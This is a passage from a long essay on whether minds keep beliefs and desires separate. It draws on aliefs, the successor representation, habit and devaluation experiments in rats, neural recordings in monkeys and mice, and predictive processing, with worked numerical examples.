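Stronger evidence would come from people who sincerely hold a belief while something else moves them to act. The philosopher Tamar Gendler collected such cases in *Alief and Belief* (2007). In one, a glass walkway extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above its floor. Visitors believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it. Yet one woman held the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and did not dare move towards the middle.

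In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and a colleague, people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat from the bottle they had labelled as poison. In Gendler's third case, she had left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money in.

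Gendler argues that these people are not deceiving themselves or anyone else, and are not unsure or forgetful. She was thinking about the missing wallet when she reached for it. She explains such behaviour by a state she calls an alief, which links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, so that something in the surroundings activates all three together. For the labelled bottle, the content is roughly "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". An alief prompts behaviour without having to combine with a desire. Aliefs resemble Millikan's states closely enough that Miyazono considers the two ideas together in *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*.

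*Resisting Aliefs* (Kwong, 2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For example, someone who believes that the sugar is safe may also want to avoid feeling queasy. The wallet case is harder to explain this way, because Gendler knew her wallet was in another city, so searching for it served none of her desires.

Gendler considers a different worry, that an alief is just three states that occur together. She replies that needing three words to describe something doesn't show that it has three parts. She also suggests that belief and desire may have developed out of clusters like a baby's "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink".

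That reply shows only that an alief could be a single state. The security guard on the walkway sees the same drop as the visitors but presumably no longer feels an urge to get off. If the perception can outlast the fear and the urge, it seems simpler to say that several states have become linked. Gendler herself defines the contents of an alief as linked by association, and she allows for aliefs that lack a feeling or a readiness to move. Her cases are good evidence that something other than belief and desire drives some behavior, but they don't show whether an alief is one state or several.

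In a second paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler describes an alief more simply, as an inborn or habitual tendency to react in a certain way to what seems to be there. By that description, her search for the wallet was a habit. What does a mind that can work out what to do gain by storing responses?

### What it costs to store a response

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between flexibility and speed. Given enough time, a creature with a model of its surroundings can answer almost any question about what would happen if it did something. Storing answers in advance lets it respond at once, but only to the questions those answers cover.

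Suppose an animal lives among 100 places and can make 4 moves from each. It could store the best move from every place, which takes 100 entries per goal. Or it could store a map of where each move leads, which takes 100 × 4 = 400 entries, plus 1 entry per goal for the goal's location.

| Number of goals | Entries for stored moves | Entries for a map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 401 |
| 4 | 400 | 404 |
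| 5 | 500 | 405 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 420 |

Stored moves take fewer resources for up to four goals, and the map takes fewer for five or more. In general, the map becomes more efficient once the animal has slightly more goals than moves to choose from.

But the entries differ in size. It takes 2 bits to pick out one of 4 moves and 7 bits to pick out one of 100 places. Stored moves therefore take 200 bits per goal, while the map takes 2,800 bits plus 7 per goal, so the map takes less storage only from the fifteenth goal. A regular layout would make the map smaller, because if the places form a grid, the rule "north takes you up one row" can replace nearly a hundred entries.

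The map also takes work to use. Looking five steps ahead means considering 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 sequences of moves, and looking ten steps ahead means more than a million. The animal with stored moves needs one look-up. A cleverer planner that recognised when two routes reached the same place would have at most 100 places to examine. The robot Toto did something similar by spreading activation outwards from its destination. But even examining 100 places may take too long when a hawk is overhead.

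Stored responses make sense for a few permanent goals that need quick action, such as finding food or escaping predators. Different limits on memory and time, such as those of an AI system, could change when a stored response is better than reasoning.

### A halfway case: the successor representation

In 1993 Peter Dayan, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, proposed a compromise called the successor representation. For each place, it stores how much time the creature can expect to spend in every other place later on if it goes on behaving as usual, with later visits counting for less. A separate list stores how rewarding each place is. Multiplying the two gives the value of being in place s:

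V(s) = sum over all places s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, counted in this way, and R(s′) is the reward there.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* with someone who usually drives home from the office but sometimes takes the subway to a bar. To put numbers on the example, suppose a visit counts 0.8 times as much if it comes one step later, and she stores a separate row for each way of leaving the office. The row for taking the car has 0.8 under "home", and the row for taking the subway has 0.8 under "bar". If home is worth 10, the bar is worth 5 and the journeys are worth nothing, the car scores 8 and the subway scores 4, so she drives.

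Suppose friends arrange a party at the bar, which makes it worth 15. The subway's score rises to 12, and she changes her plan without thinking through the journey. Suppose instead that the subway stops serving the bar, and she finds this out one weekend at another station. Someone with a map could change one entry and work out that the subway from the office no longer goes there. Her stored row still has 0.8 under "bar", and it stays wrong until she makes the trip from the office or thinks further.

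The representation saves time but takes more memory. For 100 places it needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, or 40,000 with a separate row for each of the 4 moves, compared with 400 for the map. Engineers reduce the number of entries by predicting features instead of places. In an example from Carvalho and colleagues, a household robot stores that opening the fridge leads to milk and apples, and that opening the drawer leads to forks and knives. When given the new task of fetching milk, it can choose the fridge without further learning.

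In the successor representation, the rewards can change while the predictions stay the same, so it seems to pass half of the two-way test. But the predictions still reflect the creature's old goals, even though they look like plain information about the world. They assume that the creature will go on behaving as usual, and its usual behaviour depends on those goals. If it never went to the eastern side because there was nothing there, its expected visits to the east are close to zero, and a large new reward there, multiplied by that small number, adds little to the estimated value.

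Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and others (2017) that tested whether people use such a representation. Participants learned two chains of pictures, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The experimenters then swapped either the two rewards or the routes to them, and participants practised only the second half of each changed chain. Either way, the best starting picture was now the one that used to lead to $1.

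Someone with a map should adapt to both swapped rewards and swapped routes. Someone who relies on the successor representation should adapt to swapped rewards but not to swapped routes, and someone who has stored only a preference for one starting picture should adapt to neither. People adapted to both, but they did better with swapped rewards, which suggests that they use a mixture of the map and the successor representation.

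The result could also mean that people use a map but learn about routes more slowly than about rewards. To test this, the researchers put a new reward in a place that participants had learned to avoid. People who use a map should find this as easy as any other change of reward, but participants did about as badly as they had when routes were swapped.

Musial and colleagues' larger study only partly matches the earlier experiment. One group of 130 people who drank little alcohol looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment with ten places. They adapted well when the rewards changed. When the routes changed, they switched no more often than people did by mistake when no switch was needed. Both results fit the successor representation. But the group also adapted well to a new reward in a place they had learned to avoid, which is unexpected under the standard theory and given the earlier experiment.

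The researchers favor the explanation that participants formed their predictions during the first few trials, when the task made them try every path once. Those predictions would not yet have reflected any goal. The data could not rule out the possibility that participants used a map but learned about routes more slowly. Both studies found that people adapt more easily to changes in rewards than to changes in the routes to them, but the studies differ on how much old goals shape people's predictions.

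### How people simplify their responses

The animal among 100 places stored a separate move for each, but it could store less by treating some places alike. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tested whether people do this when they learn what to do in different situations.

One measure of a policy's complexity is how much information about the situation goes into choosing the action. Suppose someone sees three images equally often and presses a different key for each. The policy uses about 1.6 bits, the information needed to tell three equally likely images apart. Someone who always presses the same key uses 0 bits.

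For a person with limited capacity, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

P(a) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s, P(a) is how often the person takes that action overall, and β is larger for people with more capacity. If β is 0, the person ignores the situation and repeats common actions. Suppose two keys earn the same reward for an image, but the person presses one of them three times as often overall. The formula predicts they will also press it three times as often for this image, whereas a standard learning model predicts an even split.

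Lai and Gershman gave 200 people online tasks with three images and three keys:

- **A shared key.** One key was a best response to all three images, and two of the images also had another key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key. They earned more, with simpler policies, than when each image had its own best key.
- **A common image.** One image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the other images, they tended to press the common image's key, though the effect was small.
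- **Less time.** Reducing the time limit from two seconds to one made people's policies simpler. They also pressed the key that was right for two of the images more often when they saw the third.

Part of the reason seems to be mental effort. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's choices best fit a model in which mental effort rises with the square of a policy's complexity, so doubling the complexity quadruples the effort.

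These results support the claim that people limit what they store. They do less to explain why anyone would use a stored response instead of planning, because the tasks involved no routes to plan.

### When habit takes over

A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers regardless of what the response will achieve. Musial and colleagues give the example of unlocking a phone without planning to do anything with it. Like the robot's rule "in the hall, go left", a habit steers behaviour without a separate goal that one could change.

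Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2005 theory by Nathaniel Daw and others about when the brain relies on habits. The theory assumes that the brain can estimate the value of an action by planning or by looking up a stored value, and that it uses whichever estimate is more certain. The stored value is unreliable at first because it takes many attempts to learn. It becomes more reliable with long practice, while planning still introduces errors each time. This would explain why rats with moderate training stop pressing a lever for food they no longer want, but rats with extensive training often keep pressing it.

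In a familiar situation, a stored response may be more accurate than reasoning, as well as faster. For a mind that can reason, this is a better motive for keeping stored responses than saving space. Reasoning is most useful while a situation is new.

### What fused states do badly

A stored response works only while the creature still wants what it wanted when it learned the response. Suppose the animal among 100 places has stored the best moves for reaching water and now needs shade. It may have passed a shady tree every day, but its stored moves don't help it get there. An animal with a map could work out a route after adding one entry, the tree's location.

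The surroundings may also change. If a fallen rock blocks one path, the animal with a map changes one entry, or two if the path ran both ways. The animal with stored moves has to relearn, for every goal, the best move from each place whose route used that path.

States that describe and direct at once become less practical when one fact bears on many goals. If 20 facts each matter to the same 10 goals, a mind needs 30 states to store the beliefs and desires separately, but 200 to store a fused state for every combination. With separate beliefs, a creature that reasons can also use an old fact for a new goal. Someone who believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet could use that belief to find a prop for a play.

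Habits can also take over when flexibility would be useful. Musial and colleagues ran their task in a virtual bar as well as in the apartment, with 520 participants, half of them high-risk drinkers. They expected the high-risk drinkers to rely more on the successor representation, which they consider a subtle form of habit. They found no such difference, but in the bar both groups seemed to rely less on that representation and more on fixed preferences from earlier learning, and so became less able to adapt when the rewards changed.

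## Do experiments find perception, value and action mixed in the brain?

The studies of drinkers and picture chains inferred what people had stored from what they chose. Neuroscientists can also record brain activity during a choice, and some think the recordings are evidence against any clean division between seeing, wanting and doing.

### Reaches that compete

In his affordance competition hypothesis, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed that the brain begins preparing several available actions while it is still gathering information to choose between them, and that these preparations suppress each other until one wins. On the traditional account, the brain works in sequence: it identifies what is there, chooses the most valuable option, and then plans a movement to get it.

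Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, give the example of a mouse running towards an obstacle. From a distance, the paths to the left and right are almost the same, so the mouse can run down the middle. Close up, the middle path ends at the obstacle and the mouse has to choose a side. It can't finish deciding before it starts to act, because it is already running. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that animals faced choices like this long before people chose between brands of food, and that the brain's basic layout dates from then.

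The main evidence comes from monkeys. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005), Cisek and John Kalaska recorded from a region that helps prepare reaches, where many neurons fire most before a reach in one direction. A monkey saw two possible targets, then waited for a cue showing which was correct. During the wait, 43% of these direction-sensitive neurons fired if either target lay near their preferred direction, so the region as a whole carried signals for two reaches at once. The cue then strengthened the signal for the correct reach and suppressed the other.

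A later experiment varied the reward. When there was only one target, the size of the reward didn't affect the neurons' firing. When there were two, a neuron fired more if its own target was worth more than the other, and less if it was worth less. This effect was much stronger when the targets were 120 or 180 degrees apart than when they were 60 degrees apart. The angle should affect a competition between movements, because two reaches can share a path only if their directions are similar. It shouldn't affect a pure comparison of values, because the rewards are the same at any angle.

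These neurons are good candidates for a fused state because their firing depends on where a target is, what it is worth compared with the alternative, and which way the arm is about to move. But in Cisek's account, predictions of reward come from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and rules come from the prefrontal cortex. Both bias the competition between actions from outside. The timing fits this account, since the neurons' activity reflected the targets' positions well before it reflected their relative reward. The hypothesis therefore describes a mixed stage late in the process, and the stages that feed it could still be separate.

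### One plan or two?

In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) doubted that monkeys prepare two reaches at once. Single neurons are noisy, so the earlier studies had averaged each neuron's firing over many trials. If a monkey plans to reach right on three trials and left on the fourth, the average will show activity for both directions, although the monkey never had two plans at once. Cisek and Kalaska had included a check against random guessing, but Dekleva and colleagues showed in simulations that the check gives the wrong answer if a monkey favours one target.

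The researchers recorded more than 100 neurons at once in each of two monkeys, which let them examine trials one at a time. They compared the activity on each two-target trial with the patterns seen when only one target was on the screen. If a monkey were planning two movements at once, the activity should resemble both single-target patterns. In simulations of double planning, 84% of trials for one monkey and 87% for the other did. In the real recordings, only 6% and 3% did, little more than the 3% and 1% on trials with just one target. When the researchers averaged the same data across trials, as older studies had, they seemed to find two plans.

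Lalitta Suriya-Arunroj and Alexander Gail replied in *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process* (2019) that they had found double plans that averaging could not explain. They pointed out that Dekleva's monkeys did not need to remember both targets, because both reappeared before the monkey had to move. A monkey might prepare one reach or two depending on its strategy. A few people who did Suriya-Arunroj and Gail's task said they had picked one target and waited to see whether they were right.

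The dispute affects how we should describe the neurons. If a monkey is equally prepared to reach left and right, the activity for "left" can't be a command to reach left, and is more like perceiving that a chair can be sat on. If the monkey prepares only one reach at a time, the activity is closer to an intention that a later cue can change.

### Signals across the mouse brain

In the reaching experiments, researchers studied a small part of the brain, which they chose because it prepares movement. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) covers almost the whole brain. Twelve laboratories, working together as the International Brain Laboratory, gave 139 mice the same task and recorded from 279 brain areas.

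Mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel with their front paws to bring it to the centre. They got water if they turned the wheel the right way, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait if they didn't. On some trials the patch was invisible, but the mice still did better than chance, at 58.7% correct, because the patch appeared more often on one side for long stretches and they had learned to guess that side.

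The researchers compared trials that differed in one respect and matched in the others. Only 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the patch was on, and even in visual areas at most about 10% did. About 4% of neurons reflected which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel, including many in the hindbrain and cerebellum, which researchers had rarely studied for this purpose. Signals related to movement and reward were much more widespread. The researchers could estimate the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 areas with enough good data, and could tell from nearly every area whether the mouse had just been rewarded.

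The last result may mostly reflect licking rather than value spread through the whole brain. When the mice licked up their water reward, many areas showed a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second that closely followed the licks. The researchers suggest repeating the recordings with mice that are no longer thirsty, so that the licking stays the same but the water is less rewarding.

A companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, found that at least 20% to 30% of brain areas reflected the mouse's estimate of which side the patch was more likely to appear on. These ranged from early visual areas to areas that control movement. The estimate is about as close to a belief as anything in the task, and it was present in the movement areas, where a traditional diagram of the mind would put only commands.

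Together, the two studies make it hard to maintain that one part of the brain represents facts about the world and another directs action. They provide much less evidence about whether these two functions work independently. Every mouse wanted water throughout, so the researchers never saw what happens to a mouse's expectations when its goal changes.

### Mixed neurons in an unmixed population

A single neuron often responds to several things at once, such as a cue and the movement that follows it. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Other neurons may carry the information needed to tell the cue from the movement, so mixed selectivity does not by itself show that a neuron is a pushmi-pullyu representation.

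Suppose two neurons each respond both to where some food is and to whether the animal is hungry, with these firing rates in spikes per second:

| Situation | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Food on the left, not hungry | 10 | 10 |
| Food on the right, not hungry | 14 | 14 |
| Food on the left, hungry | 14 | 6 |
| Food on the right, hungry | 18 | 10 |

You can't always tell where the food is from one neuron alone. A rate of 14 in neuron A could mean that the food is on the right and the animal isn't hungry, or that the food is on the left and the animal is hungry. A rate of 10 in neuron B is also ambiguous. But the sum of the two rates is 20 whenever the food is on the left and 28 whenever it is on the right, whether or not the animal is hungry. Similarly, A's rate minus B's is 0 whenever the animal isn't hungry and 8 whenever it is. On a graph of the two rates, moving the food shifts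 the point in one direction, and making the animal hungry shifts it at right angles to that. Both neurons' rates depend on the food's location and the animal's hunger, but a third neuron that added their signals could respond to location alone.

Suppose instead that the population is fused, so that both neurons fire at 16 when the animal is hungry and the food is on the right, and at 10 otherwise. The higher rate is enough to send a hungry animal to the right. But when the animal isn't hungry, both neurons fire at 10 wherever the food is, so the animal can't use them to locate the food for any other purpose.

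Researchers can test for the difference by training a simple decoder on some situations and trying it on others. In the table, a decoder trained to locate the food in animals that weren't hungry would also work on hungry ones, but in the fused population, the animals that weren't hungry would give it nothing to learn from.

Bernardi and colleagues applied this kind of test to monkeys in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020). The monkeys learned whether to release a button or keep holding it for each of four images, and which images led to a reward. The rules sometimes changed without warning. The researchers trained decoders to identify the current rules, the expected reward or the action from neural activity in some combinations of conditions, then tested them on new combinations. Neural populations in both the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex represented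 several of these variables at once, in a form that let the decoders work on the new combinations.

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in people. Patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons did a task in which the correct button for every image switched at once. After one mistake, someone who understands this can get the other images right without trying them. The separable pattern appeared in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and only after patients had learned to make this inference. It also appeared when the experimenters told patients how the task worked.

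The result in patients is particularly interesting because it connects separation with flexible behaviour. If keeping variables apart were just an accident of how neurons are wired, it should not depend on whether someone has understood the task. But a decoder shows only that the information can be separated, and the rest of the brain may not use it that way. Neither study changed what its subjects wanted. The monkeys worked for a reward under both sets of rules, so the decoders mostly separated one fact about the task from another, or a fact from an action.

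### Mirror neurons

Mirror neurons are a famous case of overlap between perception and action. Researchers discovered them in 1992 in a monkey's premotor cortex, where some neurons fired both when the monkey grasped something and when it watched a person do so. One popular interpretation was that the monkey understands the person's action by representing it as if the monkey were performing it.

Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor*, tested whether neurons distinguish between actions in the same way during watching and doing. They used three objects that looked identical. One could only be lifted, one twisted and one shifted sideways, and a coloured light told the monkey which was which. Of 240 neurons, 177 counted as mirror neurons. When these neurons distinguished between observed actions, their firing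 pattern usually differed from the one they showed when the monkey acted. For example, a neuron might fire most for a twist when the monkey watched and most for a lift when it acted. About 20% of the mirror neurons had periods when the patterns matched, more than expected by chance.

Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, found more in common between watching an action and performing it. In 67 of 240 mirror neurons, activity ranked four ways of gripping an object consistently across the two conditions. A decoder trained on one condition could identify grips in the other from about the middle of the movement, but only because of those 67 neurons. The population's main patterns of activity partly overlapped. The ten largest patterns during watching accounted for 67% of the variation in activity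 while the monkey watched and 27% while it acted.

Human evidence is scarce because researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions in Human Posterior Parietal and Motor*, recorded from two paralysed people with implanted electrodes. The neural encoding of intended and observed hand actions overlapped only weakly in the motor cortex, but more in the parietal cortex, which lies further back and helps to relate vision to movement.

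The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that mirror neurons arise through ordinary associative learning and did not evolve for understanding others. Babies watch their own hands as they grasp things, so they repeatedly see a grasp while their brain is commanding one, and the two become linked. If she is right, different experience should produce different links. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Before training, watching an index finger move made the muscle of the watcher's own index finger more excitable. After training, it had more effect on the muscle of the little finger.

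Drayson notes that Heyes's account undermines the argument that mirror neurons show perception evolved for action. The account doesn't deny the overlap, but even a perfect overlap would be weak evidence for fused states. A monkey that watches someone take a raisin usually sits still, so its mirror neurons are not directing it to grasp at that moment. The same neuron seems to take part in a description at one time and an instruction at another, much as Anscombe's shopper and detective could use the same sheet of paper.

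### Two visual pathways

In the early 1990s, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a woman known as D.F., who had brain damage from carbon monoxide. She could not say which way a slot was tilted, or turn a card in her hand to match it. But when they asked her to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. Some people with damage near the top and back of the brain, in contrast, can describe an object's position or tilt but reach for it clumsily.

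Milner and Goodale concluded that vision divides into two pathways. The ventral pathway, along the underside of the brain, supplies what we recognise, remember and think about. The dorsal pathway, along the top, guides hand movements.

Later work made the division less sharp. Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that D.F. no longer adjusted her grip to an object's size when she reached for its reflection in a mirror and her fingers closed on nothing. That suggested she had been relying partly on touch. Defenders of the theory replied that she still adjusted her grip to the size of the object she saw as long as she touched something at the end of the reach, even if what she touched was always the same size.

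The pathways are evidence for separation in one sense, because if the ventral pathway supplies descriptions that can serve any purpose, then the strong claim that all perception is for guiding action must be false. The dorsal pathway is one of the better candidates for a fused process in humans, because its information about the slot seems to be available for steering the card and little else. D.F. could not use it to answer a question. But her goal came from outside the pathway, since she posted the card because someone had asked her to, and she could have declined. Toto's map also guided its movement directly, while the destination remained separate.

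### Value without movement

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, can track value without tying it to a movement, unlike the neurons in Cisek's reaching experiments. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys choices between different amounts of two juices. The monkeys' choices showed how much of one juice they would trade for the other. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the offers, and others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their firing did not depend on the side of the screen where an offer appeared or the direction the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

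Cisek and Pastor-Bernier accept that orbitofrontal activity behaves much like an abstract measure of value. They add that it reflects an option's value regardless of the other options, whereas the premotor neurons responded only to relative value. The two findings are compatible if absolute values in one region bias the competition between movements in another.

But a value signal isn't a desire, because it combines a fact with a preference. The value of three drops of grape juice depends on how much juice is on offer and how much the monkey likes it. The planning robot in the flat would get a similar number by multiplying P by U. Finding a neuron that carries such a number shows that the brain can keep value separate from movement, but not whether it also keeps the fact separate from the preference. To find that out, an experimenter has to change one of them.

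### Spoiling the food

In a devaluation experiment in the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then removed the lever and gave the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, repeating this until the rats refused to eat the pellets. Finally, they put the lever back and counted how often the rats pressed it, without delivering any food.

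The test has to leave out the food because a rat that still got pellets could try one, find it disgusting and gradually learn to press less. Without pellets, the rats couldn't learn this during the test, yet they pressed less from the start than rats that still liked the pellets. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. A rat with only a stored rule such as "see lever, press" would have pressed as much as the rats that still liked the pellets.

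The other half of the two-way test changes what the rat knows about getting food, but not how much it likes the food. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson (1998) trained rats to earn one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. They then delivered one of the foods equally often whether or not the rats performed the action for it. The rats cut back more on the action that had earned that food than on the other. So a rat can adjust both to a change in a food's value and to a change in how to get it, as we would expect if it stored the two separately.

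Adams (1982) found that this flexibility can disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after being taught to dislike the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 learned the dislike just as well but pressed about as much as before.

Work by Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) suggests that a belief and a desire can survive after practice has turned them into a habit. They damaged one of two neighbouring parts of the rats' prefrontal cortex. Rats with damage to the prelimbic part acted out of habit even after little training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic part remained sensitive to spoiled food even after extensive training. In a related experiment, Coutureau and Killcross used a drug to temporarily switch off the infralimbic part in rats that had already formed the habit, and the rats became sensitive again. The rats could not have learned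 anything about levers or pellets from the drug, so they must have kept their separate knowledge of them after the habit formed.

Researchers have found it hard to produce the same change in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a button for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had practised for one day did not. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments, including an attempt to repeat that one, and in none of them did extra training make people insensitive to whether they still wanted the reward. People do have habits, but a few days of pressing buttons in a laboratory may not be enough to make them act against what they currently want.

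Devaluation is better evidence about separability than any of the recordings, because researchers change a goal and test what else changes. It also shows that the same animal can have both separate and combined representations of facts and goals for the same lever. Whether a rat stores them separately depends on how much practice it has had and which part of its brain is controlling its behavior.

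### Maps that leave things out

A mind could keep its goals and its map apart in storage and still let the goals decide what goes into the map it plans with. Mark Ho and colleagues tested this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022). They call the simplified map a construal, and propose that people choose one by weighing how good a plan it leads to against how much effort it takes to keep in mind:

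value of a construal = how well the resulting plan works in the real maze − the cost of the details included

Suppose a maze has seven walls, and each wall a planner keeps in mind counts as an extra half step. A planner who ignores every wall runs into one and takes 14 steps. A planner who considers only that wall takes 10 steps, for a total of 10.5. A planner who considers all seven also takes 10 steps, but the total is 13.5. The best construal includes only the one wall, because it gives the lowest total.

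Participants moved a marker through mazes on a screen, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. In other versions, they had to remember where the obstacles had been or reveal hidden obstacles by moving the mouse over them, and the theory again predicted which ones received attention.

The working map, or construal, isn't neutral, in the sense that moving the destination would change which walls matter and so change the map. But the participants could see the whole maze, and someone given a new destination could look again and build a new construal. The formula keeps the goal and the real maze separate, because it scores each construal by how well the resulting plan serves the goal in the real maze. It doesn't explain how people find a good construal without first considering all the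 walls they are supposed to ignore.

### Telic states

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) go further than Ho by proposing that goals determine which situations a mind distinguishes in the first place. In Ho's theory, a goal selects details from a world already divided into walls and corridors. Amir and colleagues take their idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we group different objects together as "cups" because they serve the same purpose, such as letting us drink.

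Their example is a walk to the park, with six possible routes from your home. If you only want to get to the park, the routes are equally good, and you can treat them as one. If you also want coffee on the way, and only some routes pass your favourite café, you need two groups: routes with coffee and routes without. The added goal makes a previously irrelevant distinction matter. Each group is a telic state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose.

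The formal definition has three steps:

1. An experience is a sequence of actions and observations, such as a particular walk. A way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others, so it produces a probability distribution over experiences.
2. A goal is an order of preference over these distributions, which may include ties.
3. A telic state is a set of distributions that the goal ranks as equal.

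The definition uses distributions because behaviour and its results can vary. If only the chance of passing the café matters, two people who each pass it on half of their walks are in the same telic state, even if they never use the same street. Someone who passes it on every walk is in a different one.

Learning then means changing your behaviour so that the experiences it produces come closer to your preferred telic state. By one standard measure, the distance to "always passes the café" is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the chance that you pass it on a walk. If you pass it on a quarter of walks, you are 2 bits away. If you pass it on half of them, you are 1 bit away, and if you always pass it, the distance is 0.

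Amir and colleagues support the idea with findings that the brain's maps change with an animal's goals. Some neurons in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place, and researchers first took them to form a fixed map. Later studies found that these neurons over-represent places the animal is trying to reach. In a neighbouring region, neurons that seemed to supply a regular grid of coordinates also adjust to current goals. Amir and colleagues therefore predict that, in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus, activity representing the state of a task will always go together with activity related to preference.

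The word "always" makes this prediction risky, and the evidence so far supports a weaker claim. An animal's map of its surroundings can be more detailed around a goal and still include places the animal has no use for. Another prediction is that the brain will represent the motivational side of two experiences differently only if the animal prefers one of them, but this is nearly true by definition.

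A more basic limit restricts how far telic states merge facts and goals. To work out which experiences a way of behaving will produce, an agent needs to know how its surroundings respond to its actions. Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and set aside how it learns one. That model corresponds to the robot's P. When you start to want coffee, your telic states split in two, but your knowledge of which streets pass the café stays the same. You need that knowledge to sort the routes into the two groups.

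## Does predictive processing abolish the line between belief and desire?

Amir and colleagues let goals decide how a mind groups its experiences, but they kept the agent's model of the world separate. Some defenders of predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its input and reducing the error of those predictions, go much further. In the theory's most ambitious version, a mind contains only predictions, and what we call desires are predictions that move the body. If that is right, fused states are the norm in human minds.

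The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed much of the mathematics of predictive processing. Clark, who had earlier championed action-oriented representations, became one of the theory's main defenders in philosophy.

### Two ways to remove an error

As Yon, Heyes and Press explain in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), predictive processing treats the brain as a hierarchy. Higher areas send down predictions of the activity in lower areas, and the lower areas send back the mismatch, or prediction error.

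Suppose you expect your room to be at 20 degrees Celsius, but signals from your skin indicate 12. You can remove the error by revising your prediction to 12, which theorists call perceptual inference, or by lighting the stove and waiting until the signals indicate 20, which they call active inference. The term "active inference" now also refers to the whole branch of the theory that deals with action.

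Which of these happens depends on precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable the prediction and the evidence are. In the simplest case, the brain takes a weighted average:

new estimate = (p × prediction + e × evidence) / (p + e)

Here p is the precision of the prediction and e is the precision of the evidence. If they are equal, the new estimate is 16 degrees. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the evidence, the new estimate is (9 × 20 + 12) / 10 = 19.2 degrees. That is only 0.8 degrees below the original prediction and still 7.2 degrees above what your skin senses, and only warming up will remove the remaining error.

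A prediction that persists despite contrary evidence, such as "I am warm" when you are cold, could therefore function as a desire. The error lasts until you are warm. The theory explains bodily movement in the same way. When you raise your arm, your brain predicts the sensations you would have if the arm were already up. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where it sets off reflexes that contract the muscles until the sensations match. Clark treats the desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that you are drinking it now.

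The hen's food call has two contents, and it does its job best when its description is true. The stubborn prediction that you are warm has a single content in two roles, as Millikan thought human intentions do. But it steers behaviour only while it is false, because once you are warm there is no error left to remove. Most versions of predictive processing also hold that we perceive whatever the brain currently predicts. Klein (2018) points out in *What do predictive coders want?* that, taken literally, this would mean we reach for a cup because we hallucinate that we are already holding it.

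### The dark room

The best-known objection is that a mind that only wanted to avoid prediction errors should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), consider the obvious answer that hunger would drive the person out. But hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, and they quote the philosopher Colin Klein's description of it: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

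Friston answers that a dark room is surprising to creatures like us because we don't expect to be in one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) makes the point by distinguishing how unpredictable the input is in itself from how surprising it is given a particular creature's model. The surprise of an event is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives it. If my model gives spending today in the dark a probability of 0.001, its surprise is 6.9 for me, but only 0.1 for a cave animal whose model gives it a probability of 0.9.

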